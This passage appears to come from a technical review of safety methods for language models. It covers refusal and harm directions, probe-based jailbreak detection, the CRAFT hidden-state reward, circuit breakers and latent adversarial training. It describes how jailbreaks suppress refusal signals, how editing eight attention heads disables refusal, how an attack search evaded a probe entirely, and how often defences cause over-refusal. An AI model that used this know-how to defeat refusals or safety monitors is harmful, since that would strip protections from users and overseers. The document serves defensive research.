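Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse. To distinguish the two, researchers appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction produced "No", even though the request is harmful.

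A reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by triggering words typical of refusals. This fits the earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that refusal depends heavily on a response's opening words.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal strong. A detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. But *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts to answer, so the harm signal probably doesn't stay strong in every attack.

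*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used causal tracing to follow refusal across layers and tokens. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-3B on "How to make a bomb?" and saved its hidden states. Then they ran it on the same question about a cake, replaced the states at one token in three consecutive layers with the saved ones, and checked whether the model refused. Replacing the states at the word "bomb" made the model refuse even in early layers, as expected, since those states carry the word. In the middle layers, the strongest effect came from the next token, the question mark. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. A broadly similar pattern appeared across 40 pairs of prompts.

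This suggests a reason to look at earlier tokens as well as the last one. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix placed after a harmful request can't change the request's hidden states, only how the model uses them. Jailbreaks that reword the request or put text before it can change those states.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found a similar split among attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention block. Successful jailbreaks suppressed some early heads that contribute to refusal, but other heads, mostly in the middle layers, still responded strongly to the harmful request. Intervening on just eight of the early heads raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to over 95%. The evidence comes from few cases, since only 378 of roughly 10,000 attacks on Llama-2-7B,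 and 176 on Llama-3-8B, turned a refusal into a success.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports that refusal scores in reasoning models fall abruptly. A probe could therefore classify two hidden states in opposite ways even if they are only a few tokens apart.

### Decoding a property and using it

Papers on safety probes often conflate three claims: that a property can be decoded from hidden states, that the model uses it, and that the decoder works on unseen attacks. High accuracy on held-out examples from the datasets used to train the probe supports only the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property, and that later layers may never use what the probe decodes.

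To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this for a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's weights did little to show which features the model used.

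How researchers fit the probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target but pointed in directions that didn't control the network's behaviour, even when the training data covered every possible input to a toy model. Penalising large weights, and choosing the penalty's strength by how well interventions worked, mostly fixed this. The better probes pointed in directions where hidden states vary a lot. An unpenalised probe can instead rely on small but consistent differences, much as the probe in the worked example relied mostly on the number with less variance.

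By this standard, the evidence for the refusal direction is strong, since erasing and adding it changed refusal in 13 models. But that evidence doesn't carry over to a new probe just because it also uses the labels "harmful" and "harmless".

### Probes on unseen attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of transfer covered here, collecting 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the hidden state of the last prompt token. When the training and test sets contained the same methods, accuracy exceeded 80% in three of five models and was at least 70% in the other two.

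They then trained probes on the ten most successful attacks, leaving one out each time. The linear probes' average accuracy was 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.47 for Gemma-7B, 0.62 and 0.64 for two Llama models, and 0.79 for Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training. These averages appear to include one test with no attack left out, so accuracy on unseen attacks alone may be slightly lower. Probes built from small neural networks did no better overall.

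Probes that transfer poorly to new attacks can still find features that affect the model's behaviour. When Kirch and colleagues pushed hidden states towards what a neural-network probe classified as "success", average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21.0% to 41.0%. Pushing the other way lowered it to 4.8%. Linear probes had a weaker effect, raising compliance to 27.8% or lowering it to 15.2%.

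All the requests in this study were harmful, so its probes had to detect what makes a jailbreak work. The results suggest that different attacks work in different ways, but they don't rule out a harm signal common to all of them. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for harm itself. Accuracy was above 98% when training and test requests came from the same datasets. But one probe for Llama-3.1-8B classified only 7.5% of HarmBench requests as harmful. It also flagged 5.8% of harmless requests from a new dataset, so a different threshold would probably not have fixed the problem.

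Wang and colleagues traced the failure to surface patterns. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on familiar data. They also replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent and kept the rest of the wording, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The Llama probe classified 99.5% of the AdvBench test correctly, but it classified only 20.6% of the innocent versions as harmless. When they rephrased those versions, that figure rose to 96.0%.

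Probes don't fail on every new attack, though. Hu and colleagues trained a linear probe and their own detector, SALO, on about 5,500 prompts after removing known jailbreaks. SALO looks for local patterns across several layers and all the prompt's tokens. The table shows the percentage of attacks each one caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which sound harmful. AutoDAN is an attack that searches for fluent jailbreak text.

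| Attack | Detector | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Linear probe | 96.5 | 68.1 | 87.3 |
| Prefilling | SALO | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| GCG | Linear probe | 82.9 | 71.0 | 64.2 |
| GCG | SALO | 88.3 | 96.5 | 85.4 |
| AutoDAN | Linear probe | 99.2 | 32.0 | 98.8 |
| AutoDAN | SALO | 98.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

SALO keeps the strongest match it finds anywhere in the prompt. When Hu and colleagues averaged over the prompt instead, detection of AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100% to 0%. Simple probes may therefore sometimes fail because they read the wrong tokens or dilute a signal present at only a few tokens. SALO still depends on the model recognising the harm, so it may miss a request in a code the model doesn't decode.

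A probe is less likely to catch an attack designed to evade it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B that ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time. It blocked none of the jailbreaks found by a search that discarded every candidate the probe would have flagged. Their probe on an earlier layer separated two collections of harmless prompts from each other better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

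The choice of model can also affect how well a test represents unseen attacks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreaks. The results for two models correlated at 0.984 if only the random seed for safety training differed, and at 0.811 if the pretraining seed differed, even with the same pretraining data. Of the pairs with different pretraining seeds, only 27% had the same most effective jailbreak template out of 91. Developers who test a probe should therefore find attacks that work on their own model, because a list from a similar model may miss them.

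### Using the score as a reward

GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. The prompt's hidden states are the same for every answer, so a probe applied to them gives every answer the same reward, and every advantage is zero. The reward therefore has to come from states in the reasoning or the answer. CRAFT, for example, groups the states of reasoning traces into safe, unsafe and "rethink" clusters. Most of the probes described above were trained on prompts, so their transfer to generated text also needs testing, especially since harmful and harmless states may become harder to separate as an answer gets longer.

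An error that shifts every answer's score equally matters less for GRPO than for a detector. If a new attack lowers every raw score by 3, the mean also falls by 3 and the advantages don't change. But if the reward is a yes-or-no verdict, the same shift can put every answer on one side of the threshold, and the model then learns nothing from the group.

GRPO needs a higher score for the safer of two answers to the same request. The transfer studies compared different prompts, so they don't measure this directly. Their results are still a warning, because a probe that responds to phrasing would reward an answer that avoids suspicious words but gives the same harmful help. A more relevant test would hold out whole families of attacks, sample several answers to each prompt, and check whether the probe ranks them in the same order as careful human judges.

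The choice of layer affects whether a reward based on hidden states adds anything to output-only training. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a late-layer probe in Qwen3-1.7B that separated refusals from wrong answers. Nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens most favoured by the probe's direction were all versions of "as". The probe had mostly learned to predict the first word of the answer, so a reward based on it would mostly duplicate information already in the text.

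## A reward computed from hidden states: the CRAFT method

CRAFT includes a score computed from hidden states in GRPO's reward. Luo and colleagues, who presented the method at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, designed it to remove superficial safety alignment. Two of the reward's three terms depend on a hidden state at the end of the reasoning trace, so traces that lead to equally safe answers can earn different rewards.

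Training has two stages. The first trains small networks to convert a hidden state into safety scores. The second samples traces and answers from the reasoning model, scores them partly with those networks, and updates the model with GRPO.

### Where safe and unsafe traces lie

CRAFT's first stage uses reasoning traces with safety labels to learn where the hidden states of safe and unsafe traces lie. The labeled traces come from R2D-R1, a dataset from *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025), which trains a model to judge each step of its own reasoning and mark it as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. In that method, the model uses the marks to keep track of how safe its reasoning has been so far, and the software hides unsafe reasoning and answers from the user.

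Luo and colleagues checked the labels with the safety classifier Llama Guard. They trained on 2,500 harmful prompts from the dataset and added benign ones, because training only on safety data caused over-refusal and weakened the model's reasoning.

They also used principal component analysis to plot the hidden states of labelled traces along the two directions in which the states varied most. Safe and unsafe traces occupied clearly separate regions, with the "rethink" traces near the boundary. The pattern appeared in both models they later trained, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and in two others, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

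Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so the difference between safe and unsafe traces must line up with some of the largest differences in the data. That difference might be in topic, length or stock phrases rather than safety, and the probes that Wang and colleagues tested did well on familiar data largely because of such patterns. The labels began as marks in the text, so if a mark is still there when the program records the hidden state, the separation could also partly reflect the mark. Accuracy on traces from another dataset, with the marks removed, would be better evidence than a plot.

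The regions also differ between model families. A developer has to refit the networks for each family, because there is no evidence that networks fitted to a Qwen model would work on a Llama model.

### Stage one: three regions on a sphere

For each labelled trace, the program takes the hidden state h of the last reasoning token. A small network f, the projection head, maps it to a new vector, which the program rescales to length 1:

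z = f(h) / ‖f(h)‖

Each trace is now a point on a sphere. The cosine of the angle between two points measures their similarity, from −1 for opposite points to 1 for identical ones. Three other points, the prototypes μ_safe, μ_rethink and μ_unsafe, represent the three kinds of trace. A second small network, the safety head, converts z into a latent safety score p_z between 0 and 1.

The training loss has three parts:

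L = L_proto + w_inst × L_inst + w_cal × L_cal

The prototype loss, L_proto, separates the three regions and puts them in order, with "rethink" between safe and unsafe. A prototype loss usually has the form

−log [ e^(cos(z, μ_own)/τ) / Σ_k e^(cos(z, μ_k)/τ) ]

where μ_own is the prototype for the trace's own label, the sum runs over all three prototypes, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes them. Suppose a trace has cosines of 0.8 with the safe prototype, 0.3 with "rethink" and −0.2 with unsafe. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are 4.95, 1.82 and 0.67. If the trace's label is safe, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the label is unsafe, the fraction is 0.09 and the loss is 2.41, so training moves the point a long way towards the unsafe prototype.

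The instance loss, L_inst, makes the position of a trace stable. Losses of this type usually compare two slightly different versions of one example, z_i and z_i′, with the other examples in the batch:

−log [ e^(cos(z_i, z_i′)/τ) / Σ_j e^(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) ]

The sum includes z_i′. The loss is low when the two versions are close together and the other examples are further away, so minimizing it tends to make the projection head less sensitive to incidental details.

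The calibration loss, L_cal, trains the safety head to give scores that match the labels. The standard choice for such a head is cross-entropy:

−[s × log p_z + (1 − s) × log(1 − p_z)]

with s = 1 for a safe trace and s = 0 for an unsafe one. A safe trace with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. Calibration matters here because the second stage subtracts p_z from a safety score for the answer, so the two need a common scale. A head that gave typical safe traces only 0.6 would rank them correctly and still make them look inconsistent with their safe answers.

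The instructions in the method's public code repository, *CRAFT*, describe the first stage as training the heads. It takes about 30 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, which suggests that the language model's own weights stay fixed. If so, this stage builds a way to measure hidden states without changing the model's behaviour.

### Stage two: three rewards

In the second stage, the model writes a group of traces and answers for each prompt. The program reads the hidden state at the end of each trace and computes z and p_z. An external safety evaluator, which uses StrongREJECT scoring, estimates P(S | y), the probability that the answer y is safe. Each output then receives three rewards.

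The latent semantic reward depends on how close the trace is to each prototype:

R_ls = α × cos(z, μ_safe) − β × cos(z, μ_unsafe) + γ × cos(z, μ_rethink)

The constants α, β and γ weight the three terms. The last term adds some reward for traces near the "rethink" region, where the model has detected a problem.

The textual safety reward depends only on the answer, and runs from −1 to 1:

R_txt = 2 × P(S | y) − 1

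The consistency reward is highest when the hidden state and the answer look equally safe:

R_cons = 1 − |p_z − P(S | y)|

A proposition in the paper states that this term rules out superficial safety alignment at a local optimum. The total is a weighted sum:

R_total = w_lat × R_ls + w_txt × R_txt + w_cons × R_cons

The paper doesn't give values for these weights. The *CRAFT* repository sets them in two configuration files, one for the main run and one for the ablations (runs that leave out parts of the method).

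GRPO uses the total reward like any other. The model's weights are the same for every output in a group, so the prompt and the trace fully determine the hidden state at the end of the trace. The latent reward therefore scores the written trace using the model's own hidden states instead of a separate judge. A text judge that reads the trace could supply the same kind of feedback, which matters when choosing a control.

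The *CRAFT* reward reads only the hidden state at the last reasoning token. The repository describes the reward as penalising unsafe thinking in the middle of the reasoning, but it can do so only if that state still carries information about the unsafe passage, which may be thousands of tokens earlier. The exact choice of token also matters, because refusal scores can drop sharply just before the answer.

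### A worked example

Suppose the model writes three outputs for one harmful request. Output A has safe reasoning and a safe answer. Output B has an equally safe answer, but its hidden state lies close to the unsafe prototype. Output C is harmful throughout.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(z, μ_safe) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| cos(z, μ_unsafe) | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| cos(z, μ_rethink) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
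| P(S given y) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| p_z | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For illustration, let α = β = 1 and γ = 0.5, and give the three rewards equal weights of 1. For output A,

- R_ls = 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15
- R_txt = 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90
- R_cons = 1 − |0.9 − 0.95| = 0.95

The total is 3.00. The same steps give the other two columns.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_ls | 1.15 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
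| R_txt | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| R_cons | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Total | 3.00 | 0.85 | −0.40 |

The text reward can't distinguish A from B. The consistency reward alone would favour C, because a harmful answer after unsafe reasoning is perfectly consistent. The other two terms are needed to steer the model toward safety.

The weights can change the ranking. With the other weights at 1, C ranks above B when the consistency reward's weight exceeds about 2.7. The model would then learn to prefer a harmful answer to a safe one that followed unsafe reasoning, which is worse for anyone who sees only the answer.

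The next table shows the GRPO advantages with some or all of the rewards.

| Rewards used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R_txt only | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| R_txt and R_ls | +1.15 | +0.13 | −1.28 |
| R_txt and R_cons | +1.16 | +0.12 | −1.28 |
| All three | +1.32 | −0.21 | −1.10 |

With the text reward alone, training strengthens B as much as A. With either hidden-state reward added, training barely encourages B, and with both added, it mildly discourages B. Whether training encourages or discourages B depends on the rest of the group as well as the weights. In a group with only A and B, either hidden-state reward would be enough to favour A and discourage B.

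All this assumes that the heads score B correctly. If B is a sound refusal that names the crime in the request, and the heads are reacting to the vocabulary, its total would still be 0.85 instead of something near 3, and the model would learn to avoid those words.

### Results on two models

The main experiments use two benchmarks. The first gives the model JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The second uses StrongREJECT requests and averages the results over three conditions: no attack; PAP, which rewrites a request with persuasion techniques; and PAIR, in which a second model repeatedly revises the prompt. Additional tests use two other attacks, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN.

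StrongREJECT scores answers from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scores each reasoning trace 1 if it meets any of seven criteria for harmful content, such as insults, misinformation or methods of committing crimes. Otherwise the trace scores 0, including in uncertain cases. Lower scores are better for both.

All six comparison methods concern the model's written reasoning. SafeChain, RealSafe and STAR fine-tune on examples of safe reasoning, and SafeKey adds training signals to STAR. IPO trains on preferences between reasoning steps, and ReasoningShield detects unsafe traces. The table gives each model's average over the four scores (reasoning and answers on both benchmarks) and, separately, its score for StrongREJECT answers.

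| Method | DeepSeek 8B, average | DeepSeek 8B, StrongREJECT answers | Qwen 4B, average | Qwen 4B, StrongREJECT answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.567 | 0.495 | 0.524 | 0.429 |
| SafeChain | 0.439 | 0.387 | 0.354 | 0.286 |
| RealSafe | 0.154 | 0.061 | 0.183 | 0.144 |
| STAR | 0.112 | 0.146 | 0.159 | 0.132 |
| SafeKey | 0.166 | 0.233 | 0.161 | 0.083 |
| IPO | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.130 | 0.071 |
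| ReasoningShield | 0.511 | 0.425 | 0.423 | 0.283 |
| CRAFT | 0.074 | 0.058 | 0.117 | 0.083 |

These scores come from the paper's first version, which reports average improvements over the untrained models of 79.0% for reasoning and 87.7% for answers. Luo and colleagues repeat these figures in their conference abstract, but their conference slides give 82.1% and 89.6%. The percentages are relative reductions. For example, on plain requests from JailbreakBench, the share of harmful traces from the Qwen model fell from 68.7% to 18.1%. This is a 74% reduction, but nearly one trace in five was still harmful.

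CRAFT has the best average for both models, but IPO is close behind, by 0.010 on the DeepSeek model and 0.013 on the Qwen model. IPO does slightly better on reasoning for the DeepSeek model on both benchmarks, and on StrongREJECT answers for the Qwen model. The gaps are small for benchmarks of this size. For a proportion near 0.18 measured on 100 requests, the standard error from the choice of requests is about 0.04. Both methods were tested on the same requests, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of one or two requests could easily reverse on another set. The reported variation of at most 0.2% comes from repeating the experiments with three random seeds, so it doesn't include the error from the choice of requests.

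CRAFT didn't appear to weaken the models' general abilities. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 46.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 56.9% to 58.5% for the Qwen model. The DeepSeek model's gain on MATH-500 was surprisingly large, from 91.8% to 98.5%, while the Qwen model fell from 95.2% to 92.4%. Luo and colleagues suggest that training on high-quality reasoning carries over to other tasks. However, Chen and colleagues found that the DeepSeek 8B model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 67.68% to 63.33% after plain GRPO.

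### Removing parts of the reward

The comparison with IPO can't isolate the effect of hidden states, because the two methods also differ in their data and training algorithm. The ablations on the Qwen model come closer, since they remove one part of CRAFT at a time. Without stage one, neither R_ls nor R_cons exists, so GRPO has only the text reward. That ablation is the paper's closest equivalent to a matched output-only control.

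| Version | JailbreakBench reasoning | JailbreakBench answers | StrongREJECT reasoning | StrongREJECT answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.687 | 0.370 | 0.610 | 0.429 | 0.524 |
| Text reward only | 0.536 | 0.260 | 0.582 | 0.312 | 0.423 |
| Without R_cons | 0.447 | 0.228 | 0.512 | 0.296 | 0.371 |
| Without R_ls | 0.424 | 0.218 | 0.495 | 0.275 | 0.353 |
| Full method | 0.121 | 0.023 | 0.132 | 0.053 | 0.082 |

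The last row doesn't match the main results, where the same model averages 0.117. The average in the conference version is 0.099. These differences are as large as CRAFT's lead over IPO, but small compared with the gap between 0.423 and any of the three values. Taken at face value, the results show that the hidden-state rewards account for most of CRAFT's improvement.

The combined gain is harder to explain. Adding R_ls alone to the text reward lowers the average by 0.052, and adding R_cons alone lowers it by 0.070. If these effects simply added up, the full method would reach about 0.30, but it reaches 0.082. The size of the reward can't be the reason, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which keeps updates about the same size with two terms as with three. In the worked example, both hidden-state rewards together turned B's advantage negative, while either one alone left it slightly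 positive. This suggests one mechanism, but the result depended on the chosen weights and a group of three. Results for several sets of weights would show whether the interaction is real or comes from settings that happen to suit the full method.

### Why the text-only control is weak

The text-only control run trained directly on StrongREJECT scores for answers, the same kind of score used in the evaluation, but its score for StrongREJECT answers fell only from 0.429 to 0.312. SafeKey, STAR and IPO, which also train without hidden-state rewards, reached 0.132 or lower on the same model. The control run therefore doesn't show how well training on text can work.

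Part of the weakness comes from how GRPO works. When every sampled answer to a prompt is a refusal, the text rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if some of the reasoning traces that led to the refusals were harmful. CRAFT's hidden-state rewards still differ between those traces. The equal text rewards could explain why the text-only run barely improved the reasoning on StrongREJECT, from 0.610 to 0.582.

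It doesn't explain why so many answers remained harmful, since the text reward should provide a training signal on prompts that only sometimes receive harmful answers. Prompts that almost always receive them suffer from advantage collapse, but safe examples can help. In an ablation on Qwen3-8B by Chen and colleagues, 24.34% of sampled outputs for harmful prompts were safe when they filtered GRPO's samples but supplied no reference outputs. Adding a supervised loss on safe reference outputs raised the share to 49.74%.

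Plain GRPO can also work much better than it did in CRAFT's control. On the DeepSeek 8B model, Chen and colleagues found that it cut the share of harmful answers to StrongREJECT requests from 53.99% to 7.70%, although over-refusal also rose sharply, as described earlier. On Qwen3-4B, a close relative of CRAFT's Qwen model, it raised that share from 8.31% to 31.95%, but made harmful answers less common on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Because results vary this much, one text-only run on one model is weak evidence about output-only training in general. A fairer control would use a learning rate, training length and group size chosen specifically for it.

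A more basic problem is that CRAFT's control never received feedback on the reasoning, while the full method did, through the hidden state at the end of the trace. The gap between their results therefore combines the effect of rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer with the effect of using hidden states to do it. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards both the reasoning and the answer without using hidden states. It also uses GRPO, but a language model reads the text and scores whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of malicious content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. The score for agreement is a textual counterpart to R_cons. Sun, Liu and colleagues also found that standard PPO and GRPO made final answers safe without aligning the reasoning. This supports rewarding both, but it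 also makes the unsafe answers in CRAFT's control look unusual.

The missing experiment would keep CRAFT's data, model and training budget but replace p_z and R_ls with a text judge's scores for the trace. If that version performed as well, the benefit would come from supervising the reasoning. Another useful control would fit the heads to randomly shuffled labels, which would keep the extra variation that hidden-state rewards add to each group but remove the information about safety.

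### Judges and missing tests

StrongREJECT supplies both the reward and the main measure for answers, so some of the measured improvement could come from learning to score well on StrongREJECT in particular. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the JailbreakBench evaluation with Llama Guard. The average of the reasoning and answer scores fell from 0.555 to 0.026 for the DeepSeek model and from 0.514 to 0.105 for the Qwen model. IPO scored 0.034 and 0.137, respectively. The large improvement over the untrained models is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of StrongREJECT.

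The paper calls Llama Guard an independent evaluator, but Llama Guard had also checked the labels on the traces that trained the heads. Any systematic error in its judgements could have reached R_ls and p_z, and would then favour CRAFT in the evaluation. The check also used only plain requests, with no jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues went further in testing their own method, Beacon, by comparing Llama Guard 3 with GPT-6 and human raters. Beacon's average safety error on Qwen3-8B was 1.88% according to Llama Guard 3, 2.10% according to GPT-6 and 1.94% according to the human raters.

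Some of the improvement in reasoning scores may reflect more careful wording. In the example of the abusive letter, the untrained model's trace repeats the word "disgusting" from the request and describes the statement as deeply harmful and discriminatory. CRAFT's trace condemns the language without repeating it. This difference matters if users can read the trace, but the untrained model's trace hardly suggests a plan to comply. GPT-4o is instructed to check whether the content includes insulting language, and the instructions don't distinguish quoting an insult from endorsing one. Counting traces that quote harmful content separately from traces that work towards a harmful answer would show how much of the improvement comes from wording.

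The paper reports no over-refusal benchmark, even though the training data includes benign prompts meant to prevent over-refusal. The mathematics and programming scores can't substitute for one, since those questions rarely resemble harmful requests. The reward could also encourage over-refusal. StrongREJECT scoring treats every request as harmful, so if the program applied it unchanged to benign prompts, a helpful answer would earn less than a refusal.

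The paper also doesn't compare CRAFT with circuit breakers, a well-known defence that trains hidden states with a direct loss. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a latent reward, which takes extra compute to sample whole traces, works better than changing the hidden states directly.

All the published results for CRAFT come from the team that developed it, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. The *CRAFT* repository includes commands for each table, and the GRPO stage for the Qwen model takes about 14 hours on four A100 GPUs. An outside group could therefore rerun the ablations in a few days of computing time, using a better-tuned text reward or a judge that reads the reasoning.

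## Losses applied directly to hidden states

Unlike CRAFT's reward, a loss applied directly to hidden states doesn't require sampled reasoning traces. It requires a target that defines where the hidden states on harmful text should move, or at least what they should move away from. The methods differ mainly in how they choose this target.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that refusal training leaves the hidden states behind harmful answers intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Their method, circuit breakers, fine-tunes a copy of the model to make those states useless. For each token, let o be the original model's hidden state and h the copy's. On harmful text, training minimises the rerouting loss

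max(0, cos(h, o))

and on harmless text it minimises the retain loss

‖h − o‖

Suppose the original model's hidden state is o = (3, 4) and the trained copy's is h. If h = (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 0.96, and so is the rerouting loss. The loss is 0 if h is (4, −3), which is perpendicular to o, or (−3, −4), which points the opposite way. The loss doesn't specify which new direction h should take, so the copy may refuse or may write gibberish. To count refusals, Zou and colleagues looked for improbable text as well as the usual refusal phrases.

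At step t of T, the rerouting loss has a weight of α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss a weight of αt/2T, so training starts with almost pure rerouting and ends with equal weights. A run of 150 steps on the hidden states of layers 10 and 20, updating only LoRA matrices, took 20 minutes on one A100 processor.

Zou and colleagues used an uncensored model to write the harmful requests and answers, then removed any that closely resembled HarmBench's. If a model already refuses well, a harmful request in the text may trigger the hidden states of refusal instead of those of compliance, so they deleted the request and kept only the harmful answer. The harmless set contained ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts. For Llama-3, it also included some refusals, so that training wouldn't erase the ones the model already gave.

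The table compares the results with R2D2, a version of Mistral trained on GCG suffixes. The average covers plain requests and nine attacks. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of 10, and WildChat supplies 500 harmless requests from real users.

| | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
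| ASR, human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| ASR, prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| ASR, average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| WildChat refusals | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers only on GCG, which it had trained against, and on translated requests. Circuit breaker training used none of the attacks, but its protection depended on the subject matter of the harmful text it used. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms than broad categories did.

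As a control, Zou and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a small neural-network probe on its hidden states, using the same two sets of text. They stopped the answer as soon as the probe flagged a token, and set the threshold so that the probe and the circuit breakers refused about equally many WildChat requests. Averaged over five of the test settings, the ASR for Llama-3 was 32.6% with neither defense, 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The probe achieved 87% of the circuit breakers' reduction on Llama-3 and 96% on Mistral. None of the attacks targeted the probe, so these results may overstate how well it works, but much of the benefit seems to come from checking for harm at every token of the answer.

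Estimates of how much circuit breakers reduce a model's usefulness vary widely between studies. Most WildChat requests are far from the boundary of what a model should refuse, so OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, is a harder test. *Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) found that circuit breakers raised Llama-3-8B's refusals from 11.9% to 53.7% on a sample of 8,000 OR-Bench prompts. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) found a rise from only 10.0% to 13.3% on 130 OR-Bench prompts. Part of the gap may come from how the two studies scored gibberish. Zhang and colleagues counted unrelated answers as refusals, while Yi and colleagues had no separate category for them. On jailbreak prompts, Yi and colleagues found that the model repeated itself or wrote nonsense so often that they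 declined to report an attack success rate.

### Latent adversarial training

Circuit breakers change the hidden states themselves, while latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model to refuse even when an attacker has tampered with them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a version in which the attacker aims for a specific harmful answer. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal.

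1. The inner step searches for a small vector δ to add to the request's hidden states so that the harmful answer becomes as likely as possible. It follows the gradient, and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds a limit ε.
2. The outer step keeps δ in place and updates the model's weights to make the refusal likely anyway.

The inner step chooses a perturbation δ to the hidden states h that minimises −log π(harmful answer | h + δ), and the outer step updates the weights to minimise −log π(refusal | h + δ). The outer loss scores text, as in ordinary refusal training. The attack acts on the hidden states, but the method sets no target values for them.

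LAT trains the model to keep a margin around harmful requests. For example, suppose the probability of refusing is σ(w · h), where w has length 1, and a harmful request gives a score w · h of 1.5. The model refuses with probability 0.82. With ε = 2, the worst δ is −2w, which lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. To refuse with probability 0.95 under that attack, the model needs a score of about 5 without δ. A jailbreak written in text then has to move the hidden states further to work, but a harmless request that resembles a harmful one may now fall inside the margin and be refused.

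Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, only at the prompt's tokens. They combined LAT with a similar attack on the input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. For Llama-3-8B, they also applied a KL penalty on ordinary conversations. Prefilling succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after refusal training on the same data, and 6.8% after refusal training with the two attacks added. Refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, while the combined method lowered it to 3.3%. The combined method took nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training.

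The side effects looked small in the original tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones. As with circuit breakers, a harder test showed more over-refusal. When Yi and colleagues tested the same kind of training on OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 44.6% of prompts, up from 10.0%.

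### Removing the refusal direction during training

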